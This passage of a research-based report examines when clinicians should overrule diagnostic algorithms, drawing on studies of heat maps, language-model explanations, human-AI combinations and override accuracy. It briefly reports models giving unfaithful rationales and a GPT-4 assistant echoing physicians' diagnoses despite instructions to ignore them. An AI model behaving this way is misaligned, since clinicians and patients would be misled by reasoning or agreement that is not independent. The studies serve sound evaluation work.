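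When a clinician makes a decision often and someone counts the results fairly, those results are better evidence than her reasons. The history of mastectomy supports this, since surgeons long had reasons for the operation but no fair count of its results. But such counts are scarce for rare diseases, new hospitals and unusual patients, where a clinician is most likely to have a good reason to override the algorithm. In those cases, a colleague may have little to judge by except her explanation.

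### Do clinicians know their own reasons?

The reasons that clinicians give may not be what led them to the diagnosis. Kahneman and Klein, citing a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, warn that people cannot be expected to explain their decisions accurately. Anchoring, the effect of a recently seen number on a person's estimate, is an example. If researchers ask people whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and then ask them to estimate the price, their estimates should be about $35,000 higher than if the first question had mentioned $30,000. People in such experiments are usually confident in their estimates and firmly deny that the number affected them.

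An algorithm's output could also be an anchor. A doctor who reads "70% pneumonia" before she examines the man may sincerely cite his cough as her reason for agreeing, when the number strongly influenced her judgment.

Clinicians can also be right without being able to say why. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and worked out which signs they were using. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a training programme.

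A hospital that ignored every alarm raised without a stated reason would have ignored these nurses. The example would be stronger with a count of their false alarms, but it shows that the lack of a stated reason is weak evidence against a judgement. Finding the reasons was still useful, because new nurses could then learn the signs.

Clinicians' confidence is also a poor guide. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. He and Klein argue that people's confidence often depends on how well their information fits together, whatever its quality. The breathless man's swollen ankles, tight shoes and recent weight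 gain fit neatly into a story about fluid, but all three are signs of the same swelling, so they provide much less evidence than three independent findings would.

A study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg suggests that clinicians often become less accurate when they make exceptions to their usual rules. Twenty-nine clinicians judged from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg built a formula that gave each score the weight the clinician usually gave it. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. The clinicians had no information beyond the scores, so their departures from their usual weights were mostly noise, though many of them could no doubt have given a reason for each one.

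### Regular cues and good feedback

Kahneman had long studied how intuitive judgements go wrong, and Klein had long studied experts whose intuitions work. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but they settled on the same two conditions. The task must offer cues that are regularly linked to the outcome, and the expert must have had enough practice and good feedback to learn them. A colleague can check both conditions without hearing the clinician's explanation.

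The neonatal nurses met both conditions. Infections cause early signs in babies, and an experienced nurse has seen many sick babies and soon learned from blood tests whether she was right about them. If she doubts an algorithm that rates a baby's risk of infection as low, a doctor should take her doubt seriously even if she can't explain it.

Radiologists who read breast screening images have regular cues too, but much of their feedback is slow or missing. If a radiologist recalls a woman for more tests, the hospital usually finds out within weeks whether she has cancer. But if the radiologist clears her, a missed cancer may be found only years later, perhaps at another hospital.

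When a radiologist overrides an algorithm's negative result and recalls a woman, she can learn from the tests that follow, but when she overrides a positive result, she may never hear that she was wrong. Experience therefore probably improves her decisions to recall women more than her decisions to clear them, even if she can explain both equally well. A screening service could partly correct this imbalance by sending radiologists the later diagnoses of women they had cleared.

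A clinician can meet the conditions for one diagnosis and not for another. In a 1992 review of professions, James Shanteau listed nurses and physicians among both the real experts and the poor performers, because they did well at some tasks and badly at others. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is typical. A doctor's good record with pneumonia is therefore weak evidence that she is right about a rare lung disease she has seen twice, however fluently she explains her diagnosis.

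### What a heat map or a written rationale reveals

The two conditions also apply to algorithms. An image classifier gets plenty of practice, with a label on each training image as feedback. But some labels may be wrong, and its cues may be regular only in the hospitals that supplied the images, as with the COVID-19 networks and their letters. A language model has learned mostly by predicting text, which gave it feedback about words and not about what happened to patients. Developers can train it further on cases with known diagnoses, but its fluency developed under different conditions from its medical judgement, so a clinician should not treat fluency as a sign of good judgement.

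A heat map is a coloured layer over an image that marks the areas that most influenced an algorithm's output. It does not show what the algorithm detected there. If the colour covers the lower left lung, the algorithm may have detected the cloudiness of pneumonia, fluid from a failing heart or the outline of a medical device. The map is therefore more useful for exposing a mistake than for confirming a diagnosis. Colour on the collarbones is a good reason to doubt a diagnosis of pneumonia. Colour on the lungs supports the diagnosis only weakly, because the algorithm may still have misread the right area.

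A language model's written reasoning is easier to read than a heat map, but harder to interpret as an account of how the model works. A rationale is faithful if it describes what drove the answer. If the model writes the rationale after the answer, the rationale cannot have influenced it. If the model writes its reasoning first, the reasoning can affect the answer, but so may details of the case that the text doesn't mention. Researchers can test for this by changing one detail, such as the patient's age, and running the model again. If the diagnosis changes but neither rationale mentions age, the rationales left out something that affected the diagnosis.

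Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, note that researchers have found models' explanations to be unfaithful, which makes them "of little help to verify a model's reasoning process". In Spitzer and colleagues' own material, GPT-4, an older model, gave some correct diagnoses with faulty explanations. When they asked it for short answers or lists, it also gave some wrong diagnoses with sound explanations.

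An unfaithful rationale can still be useful. If a model's rationale cites fluid around the left lung, a radiologist can check the scan for it, and if the fluid is there, it supports the diagnosis whether or not it influenced the model. Similarly, a doctor may misremember what first made her suspicious and still cite a finding that supports her diagnosis. Faithfulness matters more to someone trying to predict how the algorithm will behave with the next patient, because that depends on what it actually responds to.

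### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

Regulators have hoped that clinicians would notice an algorithm's mistakes if they could see its reasons. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

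The clinicians first judged two cases without help, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then judged six cases with an algorithm's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also see explanations of the predictions, while 231 saw only the predictions. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations were heat maps, and one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. That model's heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs.

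| Algorithm | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

A clinician who understood the heat map of the biased model could have ignored its prediction and relied on the rest of the case, which should have brought her accuracy back to about 73%. But the heat maps recovered only 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), leaving most of the loss, and it is unclear from the trial whether they helped slightly or not at all. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have stayed about four points below their baseline.

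Sarah Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. That may be the main difficulty. A heat map that highlights the bones is an obvious warning to someone who knows that models can rely on shortcuts, but a hurried clinician may take it as a sign that the algorithm has detected something she missed. The researchers also gave their biased models crude, visible errors. Subtler errors, with heat maps that cover the lungs, would presumably be harder to catch.

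Smaller studies suggest the same. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) gave 69 physicians twelve chest X-rays each. Some X-rays came with no advice, some with only a diagnosis, and some with a diagnosis and a heat map. Others came with a diagnosis and, for comparison, four X-rays of patients whom physicians had confirmed had the same disease. The algorithm's diagnoses were right about two-thirds of the time.

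When the advice was right, physicians were correct in 64% of cases with the diagnosis alone, 65% with the heat map and 69% with the comparison images. When it was wrong, the figures were 27%, 25% and 27%. Physicians without any advice got 24% of the same difficult cases right, so the wrong advice did no visible harm here. But neither kind of explanation helped physicians reject it. Each physician saw only about one wrong diagnosis in each format, so the margins of error are wide.

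A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were correct 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an algorithm's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. A 2025 review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found that the most consistent influences were whether the advice was correct and what clinicians already thought of AI. Explanations had less consistent effects.

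Some studies are more favourable, but a study can show that explanations help clinicians catch errors only if some of the advice it tests is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a study, anything that makes clinicians agree with the advice more often will look like an improvement. Suppose an algorithm is right in 90 of 100 cases, and explanations raise clinicians' acceptance of both correct and wrong advice from 80% to 90%. Clinicians then accept 81 correct diagnoses instead of 72, and 9 wrong ones instead of 8. They will probably be more accurate overall, but no better at telling good advice from bad.

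Spitzer and colleagues, who did include wrong advice, report the best recent result for written reasoning. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each from a short description and one or two scans. A control group had no help. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning ending in one diagnosis. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those given the bare diagnosis.

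The researchers think the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors, but their figures only partly support this. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning gave the same answer as the model in 30% of cases. Those who saw the bare diagnosis did so in 25% or 31%, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was sound. So compared with the bare diagnosis, the reasoning made no clear difference to how often radiologists repeated the model's mistakes. Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses did much worse, giving the model's wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth disease.

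Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage of the reasoning persisted in an analysis that adjusted for this difference in accuracy. It was no longer statistically significant among cases where the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format, but the researchers point out that this comparison leaves out cases where the advice made more difference.

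The radiologists also paid little attention to whether the reasoning was sound. When the step-by-step diagnosis was correct, they gave the same answer 91% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94% if it was faulty. They may have recognised the disease from the scan and skimmed the text, which would be sensible. But their agreement was not evidence that they had checked the explanation and found it sound.

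### When a rationale counts as evidence

A clinician's rationale adds nothing to an algorithm's estimate if it only arranges the recorded findings into a story. A colleague who raised the probability because of such a story would be committing correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent.

An explanation counts as evidence if it names a relevant fact that the algorithm was not given. The man's missed water tablets are such a fact, and the colleague can confirm that he missed them and judge how much this matters. Suppose that, among patients with the same recorded findings, having recently stopped these tablets is three times as common in those with heart failure as in those without. The man's chance of heart failure then rises from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to about 43% (odds of 3 to 4). The missing fact can also concern the algorithm's training data,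 such as why the asthmatics in it survived.

An explanation can also become more credible by correctly predicting a finding that nobody has looked for yet. If fluid from a failing heart explains the man's breathlessness, a blood test for strain on the heart should give a high result. Suppose the result is high in 90% of such patients with heart failure and 15% of those without, whether or not they stopped their tablets. A high result then multiplies the odds of heart failure by 6, raising the probability from 43% to about 82%. A normal result lowers it to about 8%, and the doctor should then give up her explanation.

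The prediction has to be one that would probably fail if she were wrong. Predicting that the man would feel tired would be a weak test. If 80% of such patients with heart failure are tired, and so are 64% of the others, finding that he is tired only raises the probability of heart failure from 43% to 48%. She should also make the prediction before the result arrives. A doctor who is ready to explain a high result by heart failure, and a normal one by heart failure that the test missed, gives her colleague no way to find out that she is wrong.

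A language model's rationale can meet the same standard. The model has only its inputs and what it learned in training, so its rationale can't reveal that the man stopped his tablets if nobody has recorded it. But the rationale can include a suggestion to ask him, or a prediction of what a blood test will show. A clinician can follow up either one without knowing whether the rationale reflects how the model reached its answer.

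Some good judgements will fail this standard. The neonatal nurses who raised early alarms, for example, had no new fact to report and predicted nothing beyond the infection itself. When a clinician can say only that a patient looks wrong to her, her colleagues have to rely on her record of being right about such patients, if one exists.

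## Do clinicians and algorithms together diagnose better than either alone?

A hospital with a diagnostic algorithm can rely on the clinician's judgement, on the algorithm, or on a clinician who has seen the algorithm's output. Only the last option can produce better diagnoses than either the clinician or the algorithm alone, because the clinician can use the algorithm to catch her own mistakes and override it when it is wrong. In experiments, people with an algorithm do better on average than people without one, but worse than the person or the algorithm alone, whichever is better.

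### The average of 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed, so they could test for complementarity by comparing the pair with whichever did better alone.

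Their measure was Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores vary. If the standard deviation of clinicians' accuracy is 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.2 means the pair scored 2 points lower than the better of the two alone. Across 370 comparisons, the average *g* was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the pair did somewhat worse on average. The pair did better than people alone, with an average *g* of +0.64, so a researcher who never measured the AI alone would have judged most of these collaborations a success.

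The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (average *g* = −0.54). When people were better, the pair did better than people alone (average *g* = +0.46). In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to take advice about it.

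The meta-analysis illustrates this with experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People working alone identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time, and with the AI they reached 69%, four points below the AI alone. People working alone classified birds correctly 81% of the time, and with the AI they reached 90%, which was better than either alone. The suggestion is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it directly.

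In a *JAMA* essay, Emanuel and his co-authors cited a meta-analysis of 106 experiments to argue that doctors will worsen the results of an algorithm that outperforms them. The average effect of −0.54 supports them, but it does not show that supervision must lower accuracy. In 315 of the comparisons, researchers measured accuracy at choosing between options. People and AI together were more accurate than the AI alone in 165 of these, and more accurate than either alone in 140. Some of these gains will be due to chance, and many come from tasks at which people were already better than the AI. Still, results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital.

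Vaccaro and colleagues' result is an especially poor guide to medicine. They included some experiments that tested doctors, for example on skin cancer or the choice of an antidepressant, but did not analyse these separately. In 164 of the 370 comparisons, the participants were crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online. Doctors have training in the task and information that the AI lacks, while a crowdworker judging a hotel review usually has neither. Doctors' overrides should therefore be better, though the studies of heart attacks and urinary infections suggest that they will still include predictable mistakes.

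Only three of the experiments divided the work between people and the AI in advance. In one, by Lee and colleagues (2021), physical therapists reviewed an algorithm's analysis of a patient and gave feedback on particular features, and the algorithm then produced the assessment. These assessments were right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the algorithm without feedback. This resembles the arrangement that Meehl's evidence favoured, in which clinicians supply observations and a formula combines them.

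In October 2026, the same researchers published a larger meta-analysis that covers only generative AI, such as language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the results, and checked only small samples of this work themselves. The agents found 420 eligible papers. As before, people did better with AI than without it (*g* = +0.53), but people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone (*g* = −0.35).

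The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers had measured the AI alone. The agents began their search from a review of language models in clinical medicine and from reviews of education, programming and creative work, and the averages mix all these fields. The newer models are much more capable than most of the AI in the 2024 analysis, so the similar results suggest that a better model does not by itself make people and AI work together better.

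### Radiologists with predictions and patient context

Agarwal and colleagues designed their experiment to find out why such partnerships fail. Radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from CheXpert, the image classifier, and with and without contextual information about the patient, which CheXpert could not use.

The context improved the radiologists' performance. CheXpert's predictions did not improve it on average, although most of the radiologists could have been more accurate by copying them. The researchers attributed this to two errors in how radiologists combined the predictions with their own evidence.

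To combine them correctly, a radiologist needs Bayes' rule. Let *h* be everything she has observed and *a* the algorithm's output. Her odds that the patient is ill should then be:

P(ill | *a*, *h*) / P(well | *a*, *h*) = [P(ill | *h*) / P(well | *h*)] × [P(*a* | ill, *h*) / P(*a* | well, *h*)]

The first bracket is her odds before she sees the output, and the second is the output's likelihood ratio among patients who look the same to her. Taking logarithms turns the product into the sum described earlier.

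A radiologist who commits correlation neglect leaves *h* out of the second bracket and uses P(*a* | ill) / P(*a* | well), the ratio for patients in general. A radiologist who shows automation neglect raises the second bracket to a power *b* smaller than 1, which weakens its effect.

Suppose an algorithm flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it, a ratio of 4. A radiologist sees a shadow on a patient's lung and puts his chance of pneumonia at 50%. The algorithm flags his X-ray, but it reacts to shadows too. Among patients with a shadow like his, it flags 90% of those with pneumonia and 60% of those without, a ratio of 1.5. The correct probability is therefore 60%.

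She is equally unsure about a second patient, but this time she bases her judgment on his fever and long cough, which the algorithm does not take into account. It flags his X-ray as well. If the flag is as informative about him as about patients in general, the ratio is 4 and the correct probability is 80%. The table shows what she would conclude about each patient if she made one or both errors, with *b* equal to 0.5 for automation neglect.

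| Why she was unsure | Correct probability | With correlation neglect | With automation neglect | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shadow on the X-ray | 60% | 80% | 55% | 67% |
| Fever and a long cough | 80% | 80% | 67% | 67% |

With both errors, she gives each patient a 67% chance of pneumonia. The errors partly cancel out for the first patient, but she can no longer tell that the second is much more likely to be ill. She should treat only the second patient whether her treatment threshold is 65% or 70%, but she will treat both at 65% and neither at 70%.

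An accurate algorithm can therefore improve some diagnoses and worsen others, with little average benefit. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, this happened in the radiology experiment, where predictions made diagnoses worse in some circumstances. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports automation neglect in an experiment in another setting, where participants relied on their own first assessments even though the AI's recommendations were often more accurate.

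Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, hospitals should give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the algorithm alone, and seldom to a radiologist who has seen the algorithm's output. In practice, people do not ignore the output when it does not help.

If the algorithm is almost certainly right, a radiologist who gives its prediction too little weight will make the diagnosis worse than the algorithm's alone. If its prediction is uncertain, it adds little information, and she may double-count what it does add. She should then do better with only the X-ray and the patient's context. Showing her the prediction is worthwhile only for cases in between, where it adds enough to outweigh her errors in using it. Sorting the cases is a separate problem, and the recommendation would change if training or a better display corrected those errors.

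### How much the evidence overlaps

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* turns this reasoning into a general theory. The benefit of showing a clinician an algorithm's output is the value of the new information minus the harm she does by misusing it. If *v*(*H*) is the value of her information, and *v*(*A*, *H*) is the value of her information and the algorithm's together when someone uses both perfectly, the new information is worth:

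*v*(*A* | *H*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*)

The value an algorithm adds to a clinician's judgment can be close to zero, even if the algorithm is very accurate, when it repeats what the clinician already knows. It can also be larger than the value of the algorithm's output alone. Suppose that 1% of patients with some complaint have a rare disease, and that doctors should treat it if its probability is at least 30%. A doctor notices a sign with a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the probability to about 7%. An algorithm finds a pattern in the laboratory results that also has a ratio of 8. Neither finding alone would justify treatment, but if they are independent, together they raise the probability to about 39%.

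The theory measures overlap as the share of the algorithm's information that the clinician already has. It assumes that she ignores this overlap, and works out what happens as the algorithm improves:

| Overlap | Weak algorithm | Stronger algorithm | Very strong algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Clinician with algorithm is best | Clinician with algorithm is best | Algorithm alone is best |
| Intermediate | Clinician alone is best | Clinician with algorithm is best | Algorithm alone is best |
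| High | Clinician alone is best | Clinician alone or algorithm alone is best | Algorithm alone is best |

In each case, a sufficiently strong algorithm does best alone, because the clinician keeps making the same error while her input adds less and less as the algorithm improves. This agrees with Emanuel's forecast, but it assumes that clinicians never learn to use algorithms better. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) relaxes this assumption by letting clinicians differ in how far they recognise the overlap and how much they trust the AI. It derives similar boundaries between cases where AI helps, harms or should work alone.

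The theory also treats overlap as roughly constant for a given medical task, on the grounds that a better algorithm draws more information from the same sources. But hospitals can add to these sources, for instance by recording urine dipstick results. The overlap then increases, which weakens the case for showing the doctor the algorithm's output.

### Two conditions for complementarity

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, make no assumptions about how clinicians reason. They look only at whether the clinician's first answer, the algorithm's answer and the final decision were right. If clinician and algorithm disagree about a yes-or-no diagnosis, there are four possible outcomes:

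| Clinician's first answer | Algorithm's answer | Final decision | What the clinician did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Overrode a wrong answer |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Overrode a correct answer |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted a correct answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Accepted a wrong answer |

Suppose that whenever the clinician and the algorithm agree, their shared answer is the final decision. The pair is then more accurate than the algorithm alone only if the clinician overrides more wrong answers than correct ones, the same condition as in the example of 100 disagreements. The pair is more accurate than the clinician alone only if she accepts more correct answers than wrong ones when the algorithm disagrees with her. Both conditions must hold for complementarity, meaning that the pair is more accurate than either alone.

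Emanuel argues that the first condition becomes harder to meet as the algorithm improves. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found what they call a "dominance trap", in which clinicians corrected the algorithm less when it had a large advantage, and so could lose even the few gains that remained. Some pairs still achieved complementarity despite automation bias, because the clinicians and the algorithm tended to make different mistakes.

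When a clinician and an algorithm make different mistakes, even a fixed rule for combining their judgments can correct some of them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 women at a screening service have breast cancer. A radiologist and an algorithm each detect 80% of the cancers and wrongly flag 10% of the healthy women, and their errors are independent.

| Who is recalled | Cancers missed | Healthy women recalled |
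|---|---|---|
| Women flagged by the radiologist | 10 | 95 |
| Women flagged by both | 18 | about 10 |
| Women flagged by either | 2 | about 180 |

Recalling only women whom both the radiologist and the algorithm flag is better than using the radiologist alone if a missed cancer is less than about 11 times as bad as a needless recall. If a missed cancer is worse than that, recalling women whom either flags is better. So one of the two joint rules always improves on a single reader, and neither requires anyone to judge whether the radiologist or the algorithm is right about a particular woman.

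But neither rule would change anything if the radiologist and the algorithm, each as accurate as before, missed the same cancers and flagged the same healthy women. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that, for this reason, no fixed rule based only on each one's overall accuracy can guarantee complementarity. In practice, both read the same image, so their errors probably overlap to some extent, and a hospital has to measure how much.

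### A language model as a first or second opinion

In the 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to how 50 physicians scored on written cases. The scores were shares of the marks available for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps, not shares of patients correctly diagnosed. The researchers suggested that the physicians lacked skill and experience in prompting the model. About a third had never used generative AI before.

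Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether a better method of collaboration would help. They gave 70 physicians the same cases and used the same marking scheme. They instructed their version of GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, compare its analysis with the physician's, point out disagreements and criticise both analyses. The physician could then discuss the case with it before giving a final answer.

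The researchers randomly assigned sessions of up to five physicians to one of two orders. In one, 27 physicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians answered first, using ordinary references, and could revise their answers after seeing the model's analysis. Their first answers served as the baseline for physicians without AI.

| Trial | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
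|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first (means) | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, model second (means) | 75% | 82% | 87% |

Physicians in the later trial improved much more and came close to the model's own score but did not exceed it, and the difference between them and the model was not statistically significant. The trial therefore provides no evidence that physicians and the model perform better together than the model does alone, but it does show that physicians can keep most of a model's advantage.

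Everett and colleagues credit the design of the collaboration, since the model alone scored about the same in both trials. That is probably part of the explanation, but other things had changed too. Only 8% of the physicians in the later trial were new to generative AI. A member of the research team also showed them how to paste the whole case into the system, so the model's answer depended less on how well they asked questions. The physicians who answered first had a second chance at each case, which might have raised their scores a little even without the model.

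Whether physicians saw the model's analysis first or second made no clear difference to their total score. Those who saw it first scored 3.0 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6. They scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient. When physicians consulted the model second, its advice raised their marks for these parts in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

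A second opinion from the model might be safer because the physician has to think before she sees its answer, but the model also sees hers and may be swayed by it. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when she answered first, compared with 3% when the model went first. This happened even though the model had been told to disregard her answer. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the trial, and the sample is small, but other studies have also found that language models tend to agree with their users.

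A physician who gives the model her diagnosis and gets the same one back may take this as independent confirmation, which is correlation neglect again if the model partly based its answer on hers. A hospital could avoid this by having the model analyse the case before it receives her diagnosis, and showing her the analysis only after she has recorded her diagnosis. Neither group in the trial worked this way.

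### Diagnosis during a conversation

The written cases in these trials already contained the patient's history, examination and test results, so the physicians did not have to decide what to ask. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listened to consultations as they happened. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by a language model. The researchers chose difficult cases and randomly decided in which consultations the doctor could see the diagnoses, questions and physical examinations the assistant suggested.

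The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. Their list included the correct one in 65% of consultations without the assistant and 75% with it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors and cases, the improvement was 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The doctors' first diagnosis was correct in 51% of consultations without the assistant and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

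The assistant may also have misled the doctors. In 51 of the consultations in which doctors could see its suggestions, the main suggestion was wrong, and their first diagnosis matched it 57% of the time. Some of these doctors would have made the same mistake alone. To estimate how many, the researchers ran the assistant in the background of the other consultations, where doctors could not see it. Their first diagnosis matched its wrong suggestions 40% of the time. The gap suggests automation bias, but the sample was too small to be sure.

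The assistant seemed to help doctors most in the hardest cases, where it raised accuracy by 44 percentage points, and to lower their accuracy by about 8 points in the easiest. But the researchers classed a case as hard if doctors without the assistant did badly on it in the same trial. Some cases will have ended up in the hardest group because those doctors were unlucky, which would make the assistant look more helpful there than it was. The doctors without the assistant also could not look anything up, which probably exaggerates its benefit. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

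Cusacovich and colleagues found no significant difference between doctors with the assistant and the assistant alone. But even the assistant alone depended on a doctor, because all its information came from the doctor's conversation with the patient. If the doctor did not ask about a recent flight, the assistant could prompt the question but could not use the flight as evidence of a blood clot. A fair test of an autonomous system would require it to interview the patient itself.

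### Why the results differ

Part of the difference between these experiments comes from the kind of answer clinicians had to give. A radiologist who estimates the probability of pneumonia has to combine her own evidence with the algorithm's in one number, and can easily give either too much weight. A family doctor who is allowed to list three diagnoses can add the assistant's suggestion to her own without deciding which is right. This may be why the assistant in Madrid clearly improved the doctors' lists but not their first choices. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the physicians in Everett and colleagues' study also improved when they had to name a final diagnosis and next steps.

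The 2024 meta-analysis found a similar contrast. People and algorithms together did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between fixed options or give a number (*g* = −0.27), but not when it was to produce something open-ended, such as a text (*g* = +0.19, which could be due to chance). A radiologist's estimate is the first type of task, and a list of possible diagnoses is closer to the second. A list lets a doctor benefit from a suggestion before she knows whether it is correct, but she eventually has to decide which disease to treat.

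The experiments also differed in whether clinicians had information that the algorithm lacked. In the radiology experiment, radiologists were more accurate when they had the patient's context, which CheXpert did not have. In the trials with written cases, physicians and GPT-4 read the same text. The physicians could still correct the model by reasoning better about that text, but they had no broken-leg case to notice. In Madrid, the doctors shared information with the assistant as they gathered it, so the only knowledge they might have had to themselves was what they knew in general about medicine or their own patients.

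The trials with language models therefore provide little evidence about cases where a doctor has information that she knows the model lacks, for example because she has felt the patient's tight abdominal muscles or learned that he stopped taking his tablets. Researchers could test this by giving physicians one decisive fact that the model lacks and a different fact that it already has. A physician who uses the model well should override it because of the first fact but not the second.

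## When clinicians overrule the algorithm, how often are they right?

In two recent studies that report enough detail to count correct overrides, clinicians who overrode an algorithm were right in only a quarter to a third of cases. An average score for clinician and algorithm together doesn't show this because it includes every case in which they agreed from the start, so we have to judge overrides by looking only at the disagreements.

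### One hundred ears

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, trained a neural network on 7,335 pictures of eardrums from a hospital in Seoul. It sorted each picture into one of three main categories: chronic otitis media (defined here by a hole in the eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum), or neither. Thirteen ear, nose and throat doctors diagnosed 100 new pictures without help. Three months later they diagnosed the same pictures in a different order, this time with the algorithm's answer but no probability or heat map. The algorithm diagnosed 95 of the 100 pictures correctly.

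Of the doctors' 1,300 first diagnoses, 499 differed from the algorithm's. At the second reading, they accepted its answer in 395 of these cases and were right in 95.9% of them. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33 (31.7%).

With a yes-or-no diagnosis, the algorithm would have been right in the remaining 71, but with three possible answers, the doctor and the algorithm can both be wrong. For example, she may see a hole when the algorithm's answer is fluid and the ear has neither. So instead of having to be right in more than half of her overrides, the doctor has to be right in more of them than the algorithm is.

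Yi and colleagues do not report how often the algorithm was right in the 104 cases, but their other figures narrow it to a small range. The algorithm was right about 95 pictures, and therefore in 1,235 of the 1,300 readings. In 787 to 792 of those, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it, and in another 379 the doctor accepted its correction. That leaves 64 to 69 cases in which doctors rejected a correct answer, about twice the 33 in which they were right to reject it. In the other 2 to 7, both were wrong. The last column of this table shows the same calculation for each group of doctors.

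| Doctors | First diagnosis differed | Overrides | Doctor right | Algorithm right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 professors | 76 | 26 | 11 | 12–14 |
| 5 senior residents | 187 | 30 | 14 | 11–16 |
| 5 junior residents | 236 | 48 | 8 | 35–40 |
| All | 499 | 104 | 33 | 64–69 |

The professors' and senior residents' overrides helped about as often as they hurt. Nearly all the net harm came from the junior residents, who were right in one override out of six. The groups are small, so the difference between professors and senior residents means little, but both did much better than the junior residents.

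When the doctors disagreed with the algorithm, they rejected its answer about 70% of the time if it was wrong and only about 15% of the time if it was right, which shows a real ability to spot bad advice. But the algorithm was right in nearly nine out of ten disagreements, so the doctors still made more wrong overrides than right ones. To make the two equal, they would have had to halve the 15% rate.

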